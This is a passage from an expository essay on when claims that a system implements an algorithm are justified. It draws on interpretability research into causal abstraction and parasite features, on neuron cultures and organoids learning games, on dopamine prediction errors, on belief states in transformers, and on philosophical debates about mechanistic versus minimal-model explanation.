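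A circuit can also be stable but uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components of language models changed little from one input to the next, but largely because the same components appeared for every task. If a circuit for addition also appears when the model completes a rhyme, we don't learn much about addition from it. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but changed with the input.

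Finally, two descriptions of the same network may both be true because one is more detailed than the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that different levels of abstraction give different interpretations. The claim that a network adds *a* and *b* first conflicts with the claim that it adds *b* and *c* first, but not with a list of what each neuron does.

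### When the mapping does the work

So far we have assumed that each variable has its own neurons, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such variables. An alignment map converts the neurons' activity into new coordinates. We then swap one coordinate between runs and convert back, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls a distributed interchange intervention. For example, if the sum of two neurons' activities carried a temperature and their difference carried something else, we could swap the sum without changing the difference.

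The map must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated it may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. They made five assumptions:

- We could in principle list all the possible inputs.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For each output, every layer has some state that would produce it.
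- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly under some map. Roughly, if a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then produce a state that the later layers will turn into that output. The network doesn't have to contain any of the algorithm's steps, because the map contains them, much as it did in Putnam's argument about the rock.

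They also showed that a computer can learn maps of this kind. One of their small networks received two pairs of items and had to output whether both pairs matched or neither did. The obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair, then compares the two results. With a complicated map, this algorithm scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random connections.

In the language-model task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. It scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the most complicated map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly at every stage.

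An untrained model can't have learned the algorithm, so a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence that a trained model has learned it. The experimental results were less general than the theorem, though. For the small network, one algorithm, which began by copying the first item, stayed at around 50 per cent whichever map the researchers used. They thought their maps were probably too small to make the algorithm fit.

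### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. With linear maps, the name-order algorithm came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained language model, and the score roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. But there is growing evidence that networks store some quantities nonlinearly. Those require more complicated maps, and nobody has a principled rule for how complicated the maps may be.

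Another response is to test the map on new inputs. Its score was low when the test sentences contained only names that were not in its training sentences. The choice of new inputs matters, because the maps had scored well on new sentences about familiar names. Our second step required the same kind of test for mappings in general.

Linear maps can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a map can join two unrelated parts of a network's activity into a "parasite feature" that looks like a single working part. One of their tests concerned the hypothesis that a language model doing two-digit addition records whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry record with the second's should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

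We can build a simple parasite of this kind. Suppose two numbers describe part of a network's activity. The first, *c*, is 1 if the sum carries and 0 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second, *t*, is normally 0, and later layers add it to the tens digit of the answer. Our linear map uses the coordinates *u* = *c* and *v* = *t* − *c*, and we swap only *u*.

For 27 + 64, *u* is 1 and *v* is −1. We replace *u* with its value for 18 + 11, which is 0. Converting back gives *c* = 0 and *t* = *u* + *v* = −1, so the answer falls from 91 to 81, as predicted. The reverse swap changes the answer to 18 + 11 from 29 to 39, and the answer stays the same when both sums carry or neither does. The hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the network never uses *c*.

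The actual experiment used Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible version of the usual linear map found an apparent carry record that controlled the answer. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions of activity that the map relied on, the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. If all digits are equally common, 45 per cent of these sums carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that those dimensions did not hold its only record of the carry.

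They also found a way to spot parasites from the network's ordinary states. In our example, *t* is 0 in every ordinary run. The states for sums that carry differ from the others along *c*, but only movement along *t* changes the answer. The researchers saw the same right-angled pattern in Llama. For comparison, they examined a feature they had good reason to trust, which makes a language model write "the key is" but "the keys are". In ordinary runs, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

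### Comparing the score with a scrambled network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general safeguard. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran so many tests, without correcting for their number, that parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

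The equivalent for a neural network is to repeat the whole analysis on copies with randomised connections. Suppose the real network scores higher than all of 20 randomised copies. If it were no different from them, this would happen by chance one time in 21, or just under 5 per cent. This comparison would have revealed the perfect scores on untrained language models. It might not detect a parasite, since a randomised network can't add and so may have nothing like *t* for the map to use. We still need to remove the supposed variable and see whether the system gets worse at its task.

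### Sixth step: intervene where two algorithms disagree

Someone who claims that a system runs a particular algorithm should therefore do the following.

1. **Fix the hypothesis and the mapping in advance.** Write down the algorithm's variables, where each one is supposed to be, and how complicated the mapping may be.
2. **Name a rival algorithm.** It should produce the same ordinary behaviour by different steps.
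3. **Choose interventions that separate the two.** For the adding network, this means taking the second state from (2, 4, 7) and not from (4, 5, 6).
4. **Use inputs outside the original set.** They should differ in kind from the ones used to find the mapping, as new names do from new sentences about the old names.
5. **Report the error.** Give the accuracy along with the score expected by chance, the score on a randomised system where one is available, and any other mapping that did equally well.

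Suppose our neuroscientist has found cells in the lizard whose firing tracks *Q*, the value of walking to the flat rock. She hypothesizes that these cells store *Q* and that the lizard uses them when it chooses. The rival hypothesis is that they only receive a copy of a value stored elsewhere. Both hypotheses predict the same firing in ordinary trials. To distinguish them, she records the cells' activity when *Q* is 40, waits until it is 20, and imposes the recorded pattern just before the lizard chooses.

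If her hypothesis is right, the lizard should become more likely to walk to the flat rock. If it goes there and finds the rock at 30 degrees, the value in the cells should fall from 40 to 39. If the cells only receive a copy of *Q*, her change should not affect the lizard's choice, and after a visit to a 30-degree rock the cells should show 21, as they would have without her change. The value might also fall to 39 with no effect on the choice. The cells would then store and update *Q* as the rule says, but she would still have to find out what the lizard uses to choose.

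## Three cases in which a theory was checked against the machinery

The lizard experiment is imaginary, but researchers have looked inside real systems to test general theories. Three cases are useful to compare: a layer of neurons connected to a video game, the dopamine cells of monkeys and rodents, and small artificial networks that predict the next letter in a sequence. In each case, the theory implied what the system should do or contain, and there was a simpler rival explanation.

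### Neurons that play Pong

Byrnes had said he knew of no claim about the brain's algorithms that the free energy principle (FEP) made easier to discuss, and Leventov replied with the first case. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. They connected each chip to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball.

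Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Firing in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. The cells then received one of two signals.

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
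| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Rate | 100 pulses per second | 5 pulses per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Place and timing | All eight electrodes at once | Random electrodes at random times |

After a miss, the ball also restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from active inference, in which an agent acts to make its observations match its beliefs. If neurons do this, they should avoid unpredictable input and so learn to hit the ball.

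The first experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. There were three main controls: chips without cells, a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle, and living cultures that moved the paddle but received no input. Only the cultures that received input had longer rallies in the later period. The noise-driven paddle moved more than theirs did and played no better, so extra movement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

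The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The *t* statistics were 6.15 for mouse cells (101 sessions) and 10.44 for human cells (138 sessions). If each session supplies one before-and-after pair, dividing *t* by the square root of the number of sessions gives improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. But the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not independent tests. The human cells also started worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the chips' level. One reader in the LessWrong discussion estimated from the paper's charts that the average rally was roughly one hit and rose only slightly, with a paddle that seemed to cover almost half the screen.

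A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals. For others, silence replaced these signals for the same length of time after a miss, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. In a third group, a miss had no consequences, and the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved. This is fairly good evidence that the consequences of a miss matter, but any theory on which the cells learn from consequences would predict this result.

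Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cells' firing inside the cultures, as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after the unpredictable signal, as they had predicted. But after they adjusted for the amount of firing, it was even higher after the silence, from which the cells had learned less. They acknowledged that entropy inside the culture did not exactly match the entropy of its input, and called their results supportive but not conclusive.

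### Criticism of the words and criticism of the data

Much of the public argument was about vocabulary. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the paper's claims about intelligence and sentience in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with thirty signatories. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, which the original paper had defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also proposed that future papers include glossaries. The choice of words matters for how people report the work, but it doesn't affect whether the cultures improved at Pong. Byrnes cited the letter in support of his doubts, then agreed with a reader that it did not analyse the experiment.

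He himself suspected that the researchers had selected analyses that made the cultures appear to learn. The paper leaves some room for this suspicion but doesn't confirm it. The researchers did not fix the sample size in advance or randomise the experiments, and their measures did not fully agree. In the later period, for example, human cultures had no more rallies of over three hits than the empty chips did. But the researchers published their data, hid the conditions from analysts where they could, and reported a fault they had found in their own pilot studies, in which the equipment could record its own stimulation as cell activity.

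Byrnes's other objection would apply even if the improvement were large and certain. The signals after a hit differed from those after a miss in voltage, rate, duration and place as well as predictability. Perhaps the cells respond to one waveform as a reward and to the other as a punishment, and the unpredictability makes no difference. Kagan and colleagues themselves mentioned that the rapid burst after a hit might stabilise the connections between cells, since high firing rates are known to strengthen them.

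### Between every connection and active inference

Leventov thought there was little alternative to active inference here. A neuroscientist can explain a brain using its regions and pathways, but a uniform culture has none. He argued that we must therefore either simulate every connection, which nobody had managed even for a worm with 302 neurons, or use a general theory of agency. He accepted that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (RL) would work as well as active inference at this scale.

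Some explanations fall between these two extremes. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* describes experiments from 2001 and 2002 in which Shahaf and Marom stimulated one part of a culture and stopped as soon as a chosen group of neurons elsewhere in it fired in the right time window. After enough repetitions, the group fired quickly and reliably.

*Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* describes a rule about pairs of neurons that can explain this. The connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* gets stronger if *i* fires just before *j*, and weaker if *i* fires just after. If we keep stimulating *i*, it will fire both before and after *j*, and the two effects will tend to cancel. But if the firing of *j* ends the stimulation, *i* will have fired just before *j* but not just after, so the connection gets stronger. The network therefore learns to produce whatever stops the stimulation and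 to avoid whatever starts it. This explanation doesn't require a complete wiring diagram or any mention of beliefs.

This explanation does not fit every result from the Pong experiments. In the silent condition, a miss stopped the stimulation, so the cultures should, if anything, have learned to miss, but they did better than the cultures with no feedback. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another explanation at this middle level. In a computer model, synapses that weaken with use and firing thresholds that rise with use together made a network respond more strongly to unexpected stimuli. If unpredictability does turn out to matter in Pong, a mechanism like this might explain why.

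We could distinguish between the explanations by keeping the hit signal the same and changing only what follows a miss. The ball would have to restart on the same path every time, because otherwise every miss would introduce some unpredictability.

| After a miss | If unpredictability teaches | If the waveform teaches | If cells learn to avoid stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original signal | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
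| The same pulses in a fixed pattern | Little or none | Improvement | Improvement |
| The hit signal's pulses at random places and times | Improvement | Little or none | Little or none |
| Silence of a fixed length | Little or none | Some, because hits still bring a reward | Worse play |

The second row is decisive for Byrnes's objection, because if the cultures learned just as well from a fixed pattern, unpredictability could not have caused their learning.

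### What later experiments found

In later experiments, described in the December 2024 preprint *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues used mouse brain organoids, which are small pieces of three-dimensional tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids' task was to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. In two of the three conditions, an organoid received a training signal after the pole dropped if its recent performance was below its longer-term average. In one of these, software chose which two neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs that had previously led to improvement. In the other, it stimulated five neurons at random. The third condition gave no signal.

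The organoids reached the researchers' standard in 21 of 92 training cycles (22.8 per cent) with chosen signals, 3 of 68 (4.4 per cent) with random signals and 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) with none. The pulses had the same shape in both stimulated conditions, so pulse shape can't account for the difference between them, although the number of neurons might. Random signals helped a little compared with none. If learning depended mainly on unpredictable input, we might have expected them to help much more, but the tissue and the task were different, and the experiment did not test predictability.

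UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a success rate of 46 per cent with continuous adaptive training in the published version, compared with 4.5 per cent with random training. After a 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026), the learning disappeared when the researchers applied NBQX and APV, two drugs that block receptors excitatory synapses rely on. This supports the claim that the improvement depended on signalling between neurons.

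The RL algorithm in this experiment ran in the software that chose the training signals, but someone who watched only the pole could easily have attributed the algorithm to the tissue. Robbins and colleagues mention a report that an electrically connected hydrogel, which has no cells, could improve at Pong. An improving score is therefore weak evidence about what produced the improvement.

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Yaron et al., 2024), a later study by the group that ran the Pong experiment, compares cultures with deep RL programs. The programs got 70 rallies of training because an average culture played about 69 in a session. The paper reports that the neurons learned faster when experience was this limited. The result is interesting for engineers, but it measures how quickly the cells learn without explaining why.

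Another line of work comes closer to testing the FEP's account of perception. Isomura and colleagues stimulated cultures with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources, and neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. Drugs that changed the cultures' excitability altered what the researchers interpreted as prior beliefs. Yaron and colleagues call this the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational inference. It is better evidence than a Pong score because it links a term in the theory to something an experimenter can change. Still, under ordinary rules for strengthening synapses, we would also expect changing excitability to change what the cells learn, and these cultures weren't acting on anything.

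The Pong result therefore supports the as-if claim that cultures given consequences for missing behave, to a small degree, as though they were trying not to miss. It does not show that they select actions by expected free energy. Even the as-if claim would be stronger if an independent group replicated the result. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control*, a review of the wider field, says that measurable learning and the reproducibility of findings still need work.

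### Dopamine and the missing juice

Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the organoid study, remarked that the tissue had learned without any dopamine. In an intact brain, dopamine is the best-known candidate for a teaching signal, and here the theory names a specific number that the cells should carry. This number is the temporal-difference error:

δ = *r* + γ × *V*(next) − *V*(now)

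*V* is the reward the animal predicts from a given situation onwards, *r* is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The animal then adds αδ to *V*(now). This is the lizard's rule for *Q*, with the same learning rate α, except that it also includes rewards the animal now expects.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Let γ be 1, α be 0.5, and the value of the situation before the light be 0. The error when the light comes on is then *V*(light), and the error when the juice arrives is 1 − *V*(light).

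| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | *V*(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, with no juice | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, and it becomes negative at the moment expected juice fails to arrive. A simpler theory, that dopamine signals reward itself, predicts a burst whenever the animal gets juice and no particular response when it doesn't.

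*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the equation with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. This drop is especially informative because a cell that responded only to lights and juice would have had nothing to respond to at that moment.

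Schultz's group had made recordings of this kind before anyone matched them to the equation, so the match was partly an explanation after the fact. It was also only a correlation, so the cells might have carried the error without anything in the brain using it to learn.

Steinberg and colleagues (2013) later tested this by using light to control dopamine neurons in rats. They used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts sugar, it learns little about a second cue that starts to appear alongside the first. According to the theory, this is because the sugar is fully predicted, so δ is zero. The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, which should have created an artificial error, and the rats then learned about the second cue. Stimulation at other times did not have this effect.

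Maes and colleagues (2020) tested the burst at the cue, which the theory also treats as an error. Once a light predicts sugar, a rat can learn to value a tone that predicts the light, even if no sugar follows. This learning failed when the researchers suppressed dopamine at the start of the light. But suppressing dopamine at the start of a familiar cue did not disrupt blocking, which fits the burst being an error rather than the rat's prediction of sugar. If it had been the prediction, removing it should have made the sugar surprising and allowed the rat to learn about the added cue.

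### Looking back from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a rival explanation, in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In their model, an animal learns what comes before a reward, rather than what follows a cue as in temporal-difference learning. Suppose a tone sounds 20 times, juice follows 10 of those times, and juice never comes without the tone. The probability of juice given the tone is 0.5, and the probability that a tone preceded the juice is 1. The animal can store the second number and convert it into the first with Bayes' rule, if it also knows how often tones and juice occur.

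The two models often predict the same dopamine signals, so the researchers looked for situations in which they differ. In one test, they gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times. On a simple temporal-difference model, the first drop is as surprising as any later one, so the dopamine response should not grow. The retrospective model predicted that it would grow, and it did. A defender of the older theory could reply that the mice were still learning to notice or value the drops, but that extra assumption would need its own test.

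The older theory did better in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian and colleagues, 2025). Mice learned that a smell predicted a reward, then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice responded less to the original smell, and their dopamine response to it also fell. When a different smell came before the extra rewards, both responses stayed the same. The retrospective model did not predict this difference, but a temporal-difference model did if it represented the time between trials suitably.

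That proviso means defenders of the theory could adjust which situations they assume an animal distinguishes to fit the results, much as psychologists can adjust a prior. The equation defines only how to compute an error from the values of those situations. Qian and colleagues reduced this worry by training artificial networks with temporal-difference errors. The networks developed a similar representation without anyone specifying it.

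Burke and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Jeong, have since found that mice need fewer pairings of cue and reward to learn when the rewards are further apart. With ten times the interval, they needed roughly a tenth as many. A standard temporal-difference model with a fixed learning rate per trial doesn't predict this, but the retrospective model can explain it. The dispute remains open because each side has results that the other finds hard to explain.

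The evidence supports a limited claim about implementation. In many tasks, dopamine carries a signal very like a prediction error, and changing that signal changes what animals learn. This doesn't show that the brain runs the textbook temporal-difference algorithm, since a different procedure might produce much the same signal. Some dopamine neurons also respond to movement or novelty, which the simple equation leaves out.

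### Belief states in transformers

The third case concerns transformers, the kind of artificial neural network behind most language models. If researchers generate the training data themselves, they know exactly what an ideal observer of that data would believe.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with hidden states. One process had three hidden states and produced three symbols. An ideal observer never sees the hidden state but can assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every symbol.

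As a simplified example, suppose states 1, 2 and 3 produce A, B and C respectively with probability 0.8, and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.1. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. If we start with equal probabilities and see an A, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the three states. After we allow for a possible move, these become (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). If we then see a B, they become about (0.38, 0.56, 0.07).

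We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. When Shai and colleagues plotted the ideal beliefs for all the sequences in their three-state process, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. They then found that a linear map from the network's activity could reproduce the pattern, and that the pattern emerged over the course of training.

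For that particular process, the result has a simpler explanation. In our version, the probability that the next symbol will be an A is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of state 1, so the first probability determines the belief. A network that stored only that probability would appear to store the belief too.

The researchers' second process separates beliefs from next-symbol predictions. It produces two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and then starts again. If an observer knows where the cycle begins and has seen only the first digit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the observer's beliefs must still depend on the first digit, because it affects the third. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's internal states with the distances between ideal beliefs and got an *R*² of 0.95, compared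 with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. They had to combine activity from several layers to find the full pattern, because the last layer had lost distinctions that did not affect the next symbol.

This result is more convincing than the perfect scores on untrained networks in the previous section because the map is simple, whereas those maps were complicated enough to perform the computation themselves. The target's shape also makes the result more convincing, since a linear map can stretch or flatten a cloud of points but can't turn an unrelated cloud into a particular fractal.

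### How the networks update beliefs, and whether they use them

The ideal observer revises its belief one symbol at a time, using the previous belief to calculate the next. A transformer's attention layer can't do that, because it combines information from all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, changed the equations to account for this limit. For one-layer networks, the new equations predicted the geometry of the activity, the pattern of attention and some of the weights. In networks with more layers, the later layers refined the first layer's approximate beliefs.

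The normative theory therefore correctly described the result of the network's calculation, but not how the network reached it. Someone who assumed that a network with ideal beliefs must update them step by step would have looked for a mechanism the network didn't have.

Other follow-ups concern which beliefs a network holds. More than one hidden process can generate the same sequences. Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences whose most compact description used the mathematics of quantum theory, and found activity that matched beliefs about that description. The mathematics described the sequences and did not imply quantum effects in the computer. A researcher who considers only ordinary hidden states may therefore be comparing the network with the wrong ideal.

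*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai et al., 2026) studied processes made of several parts. A full belief about five parts with three states each needs 242 numbers (3⁵ − 1), whereas separate beliefs about each part need only 10 in total (5 × 2). The networks learned separate beliefs when the parts were suitably independent. They also tended to do so early in training when the parts were not independent, although this made their predictions worse. An ideal observer with unlimited memory would never accept worse predictions in exchange for a smaller representation, so the researchers learned something about the networks from this departure from the normative model.

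It is less clear whether a network uses everything researchers can decode from it. In the process with three-digit cycles, a network doesn't need the first digit to predict the second. It does need the first digit to predict the third, but by then it can access that digit directly, because a transformer has access to all the earlier symbols. The information in its activity after the first digit could therefore be accurate but play no part in predicting the third. The regression in the 2024 paper can't rule this out. Piotrowski and colleagues' work is stronger evidence because it explains how the attention layer produces the beliefs, but that explanation doesn't show what depends on them.

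We could test this directly with an interchange intervention, replacing the belief recorded after a first digit of 0 with the one recorded after a 1 and leaving everything else, including the symbols, unchanged. The network's prediction for the third digit should reverse if later steps use that belief, and stay the same if they read the symbols again. Until someone observes the reversal in a given network, it is safer to claim only that its implementation computes these beliefs, not that its predictions depend on them.

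### What each theory put at risk

None of these experiments tested a general principle that covers every system or established what a system was for. They differ in how much the theory specified about the system's internals before anyone looked. The temporal-difference equation requires a signal that goes negative when an expected reward doesn't arrive, and the theory of ideal prediction requires a particular fractal. Either could easily have been absent from a system that behaved well. A monkey might learn to expect juice without having any cell that responds to its absence, and a transformer might predict symbols well using a collection of rules of thumb.

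Kagan and colleagues used active inference to make a prediction about behaviour, which also follows from several simpler mechanisms, and a rough prediction about entropy, which rose most after silence, the feedback from which the cells learned less. Defenders of active inference could be more specific. They could say which activity in the culture represents the expected unpredictability of moving the paddle up or down, record that activity before each movement, and then change it to see whether the paddle goes the other way.

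## Choosing between the mechanism and the general principle

Suppose someone opened Byrnes's lizard and found every step of PPO in its neurons. If the mathematics of the free energy principle (FEP) holds for such an animal, the PPO and FEP descriptions would both be true of it. Leventov granted that the mechanistic description was more precise but still defended the more general one. Which one to use depends on what we want to explain or do.

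### What a mechanism adds to a good prediction

Mechanists start from the fact that we can predict things we can't explain. Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicts where a planet will appear without explaining why it moves. A barometer predicts sunny weather but has no effect on it. On Craver's view, we explain what a system does by showing how its real parts produce it through their activities and arrangement. We can multiply numbers by sliding two marked sticks past each other, but most people don't multiply that way, so a model of the sticks wouldn't explain how they do it. A model of parts that might do the job is called "how-possibly", and a model of the parts that actually do it is called "how-actually".

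He insists on this for a practical reason. A summary of a system's behaviour may work well until something changes, whereas a model of the mechanism lets us work out when the behaviour will change or break down. He illustrates this with the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's chimpanzees, which used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, three of seven learned which end to put the stick in. They kept following the same rule after he turned the tube over, even though the trap could no longer catch anything. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule still got them the peanut. But a chimpanzee that understood the trap could have predicted what turning the tube over would do.

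Whether a model explains is harder to judge when it includes only part of the mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse in the squid's giant axon. The equations show how the voltage rises and falls as the cell's membrane lets through more or less sodium and potassium. They don't show what makes the membrane do this, because nobody had yet discovered the ion channels responsible. Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse, and Craver agrees. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, argues that the model deliberately leaves out the molecules and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. Levy seems right about the shape of the impulse, since the voltage depends on how much sodium gets through and not on which channels let it in. But explaining why a local anaesthetic stops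 the impulse requires knowing about the channels, because the anaesthetic blocks them.

Mechanists accept some explanations that leave out the parts. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped, because Anna's heating made the gas expand. But the law only describes how gases expand when heated, and to explain why they do, we need to describe their molecules. In the same way, "its brain stem got too warm" can explain why a lizard left the hot box, but not how warming the brain stem makes a lizard leave. Siegel and Craver also deny that adding detail always improves an explanation.

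In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf (2011) argues that some models of psychological capacities, such as object recognition, can meet the mechanists' standards without describing a mechanism. Whether or not he is right, Craver's argument is strongest when we are asking how a system does something and have evidence that the parts we name really operate in it. It gives no reason to reject a general description that answers a different question.

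### What the gears cost

Wentworth uses a maze to make an economic case for mechanisms in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. Most people solve a maze by trying paths and backing out of dead ends. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single gap, since every route from one side of the chain to the other must go through it. Finding the chain may take longer than solving the maze, but it helps in finding every later route through the same maze.

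Suppose trial and error takes 10 minutes per route, finding the chain takes 30, and knowing the chain cuts each search to 4. Both approaches take 50 minutes for five routes, and finding the chain saves time only beyond that. Somebody who needs only one route takes 24 minutes longer by finding the chain first.

Wentworth also describes an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings but hardly got better at predicting how untried settings would perform. If the ramp had changed, they might have had to start again, whereas someone who had worked out the physics could have put the new measurements into the same equations.

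The method that takes less work can still be the right one. Manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people in South America developed an elaborate preparation that removed it, probably over hundreds of years and without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the preparation, which seemed pointless, and people who ate a lot of manioc over a lifetime became ill. Knowing about the cyanide now lets us test a new recipe or a single dish, but that knowledge took a lot of work to get, and the old recipe had worked without it. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a talk to LessWrong readers, mr-hire mostly agrees with Wentworth but thinks people should ask more often whether a mechanistic model is worth the effort.

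The argument about effort therefore holds only if we use the model often enough to justify building it, and if the gears still hold after the change we are worried about. Wentworth says that insights about gears tend to be permanent, but the insight about the maze lasts only until someone moves the wall. A map of which connections in a lizard's brain are strong could be out of date after a month of learning, while the rule by which the connections change stayed the same. If we want a model that carries over to new conditions, we should focus on the rule.

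### When leaving things out explains more

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models explain because we can show that the details they leave out don't matter. This is a stronger claim than that leaving them out is convenient. Their main example is fluid flow. When a liquid flows smoothly through a pipe, its speed falls along a parabola from the middle to the wall. Water and cooking oil both do this, although their molecules are very different. A crude computer model, in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid, gives the same curve once we average over enough particles.

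Physicists use a method called renormalisation to explain why such a crude model works. They replace each small block of the system with its average, treat the result as a new system, and repeat. Differences that matter only on a small scale disappear, and systems that began very differently end up the same. The behaviour depends only on the features these systems still share. Fluids share three such features: particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and the underlying rules have certain symmetries.

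The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections. If belonging to the same class lets the model explain the liquid, the liquid should equally explain the model, which sounds wrong. Belonging to the class also looks like just another shared feature, and Batterman and Rice deny that shared features do the explaining. Finally, an explanation that appeals to a symmetry can succeed without explaining that symmetry. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many different systems, not the behaviour of one liquid. That answers the first objection well. The second is harder to answer, but it is mainly about how to classify the explanation, and we have still learned why oil and water flow alike.

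Defenders of the FEP could say that it explains in this way too, by leaving out everything that differs between a bacterium and a person. They would then need an equivalent of renormalisation to show that those differences don't affect the behaviour in question. This is easy for some general descriptions. Suppose a system corrects its temperature at a rate proportional to the error. If the error halves in the first seven minutes, it will halve again in the next seven, whether the system uses a heater or muscles. This follows from the equation, and it explains a pattern that different systems share. Where its assumptions hold, the FEP might explain in the same way why very different things tend to return to their usual states. It can't explain why a particular lizard chose a particular rock, because that depends on the details of the lizard.

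Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a related argument about brains. One example is a computation called normalisation. In a simplified version, a neuron's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to its neighbourhood. With a constant of 10 and a total input of 40, two neurons in the neighbourhood that receive 10 and 5 respond at 0.2 and 0.1. If every input becomes ten times stronger, they respond at about 0.24 and 0.12, so the responses stay within a narrow range and the first is still twice the second.

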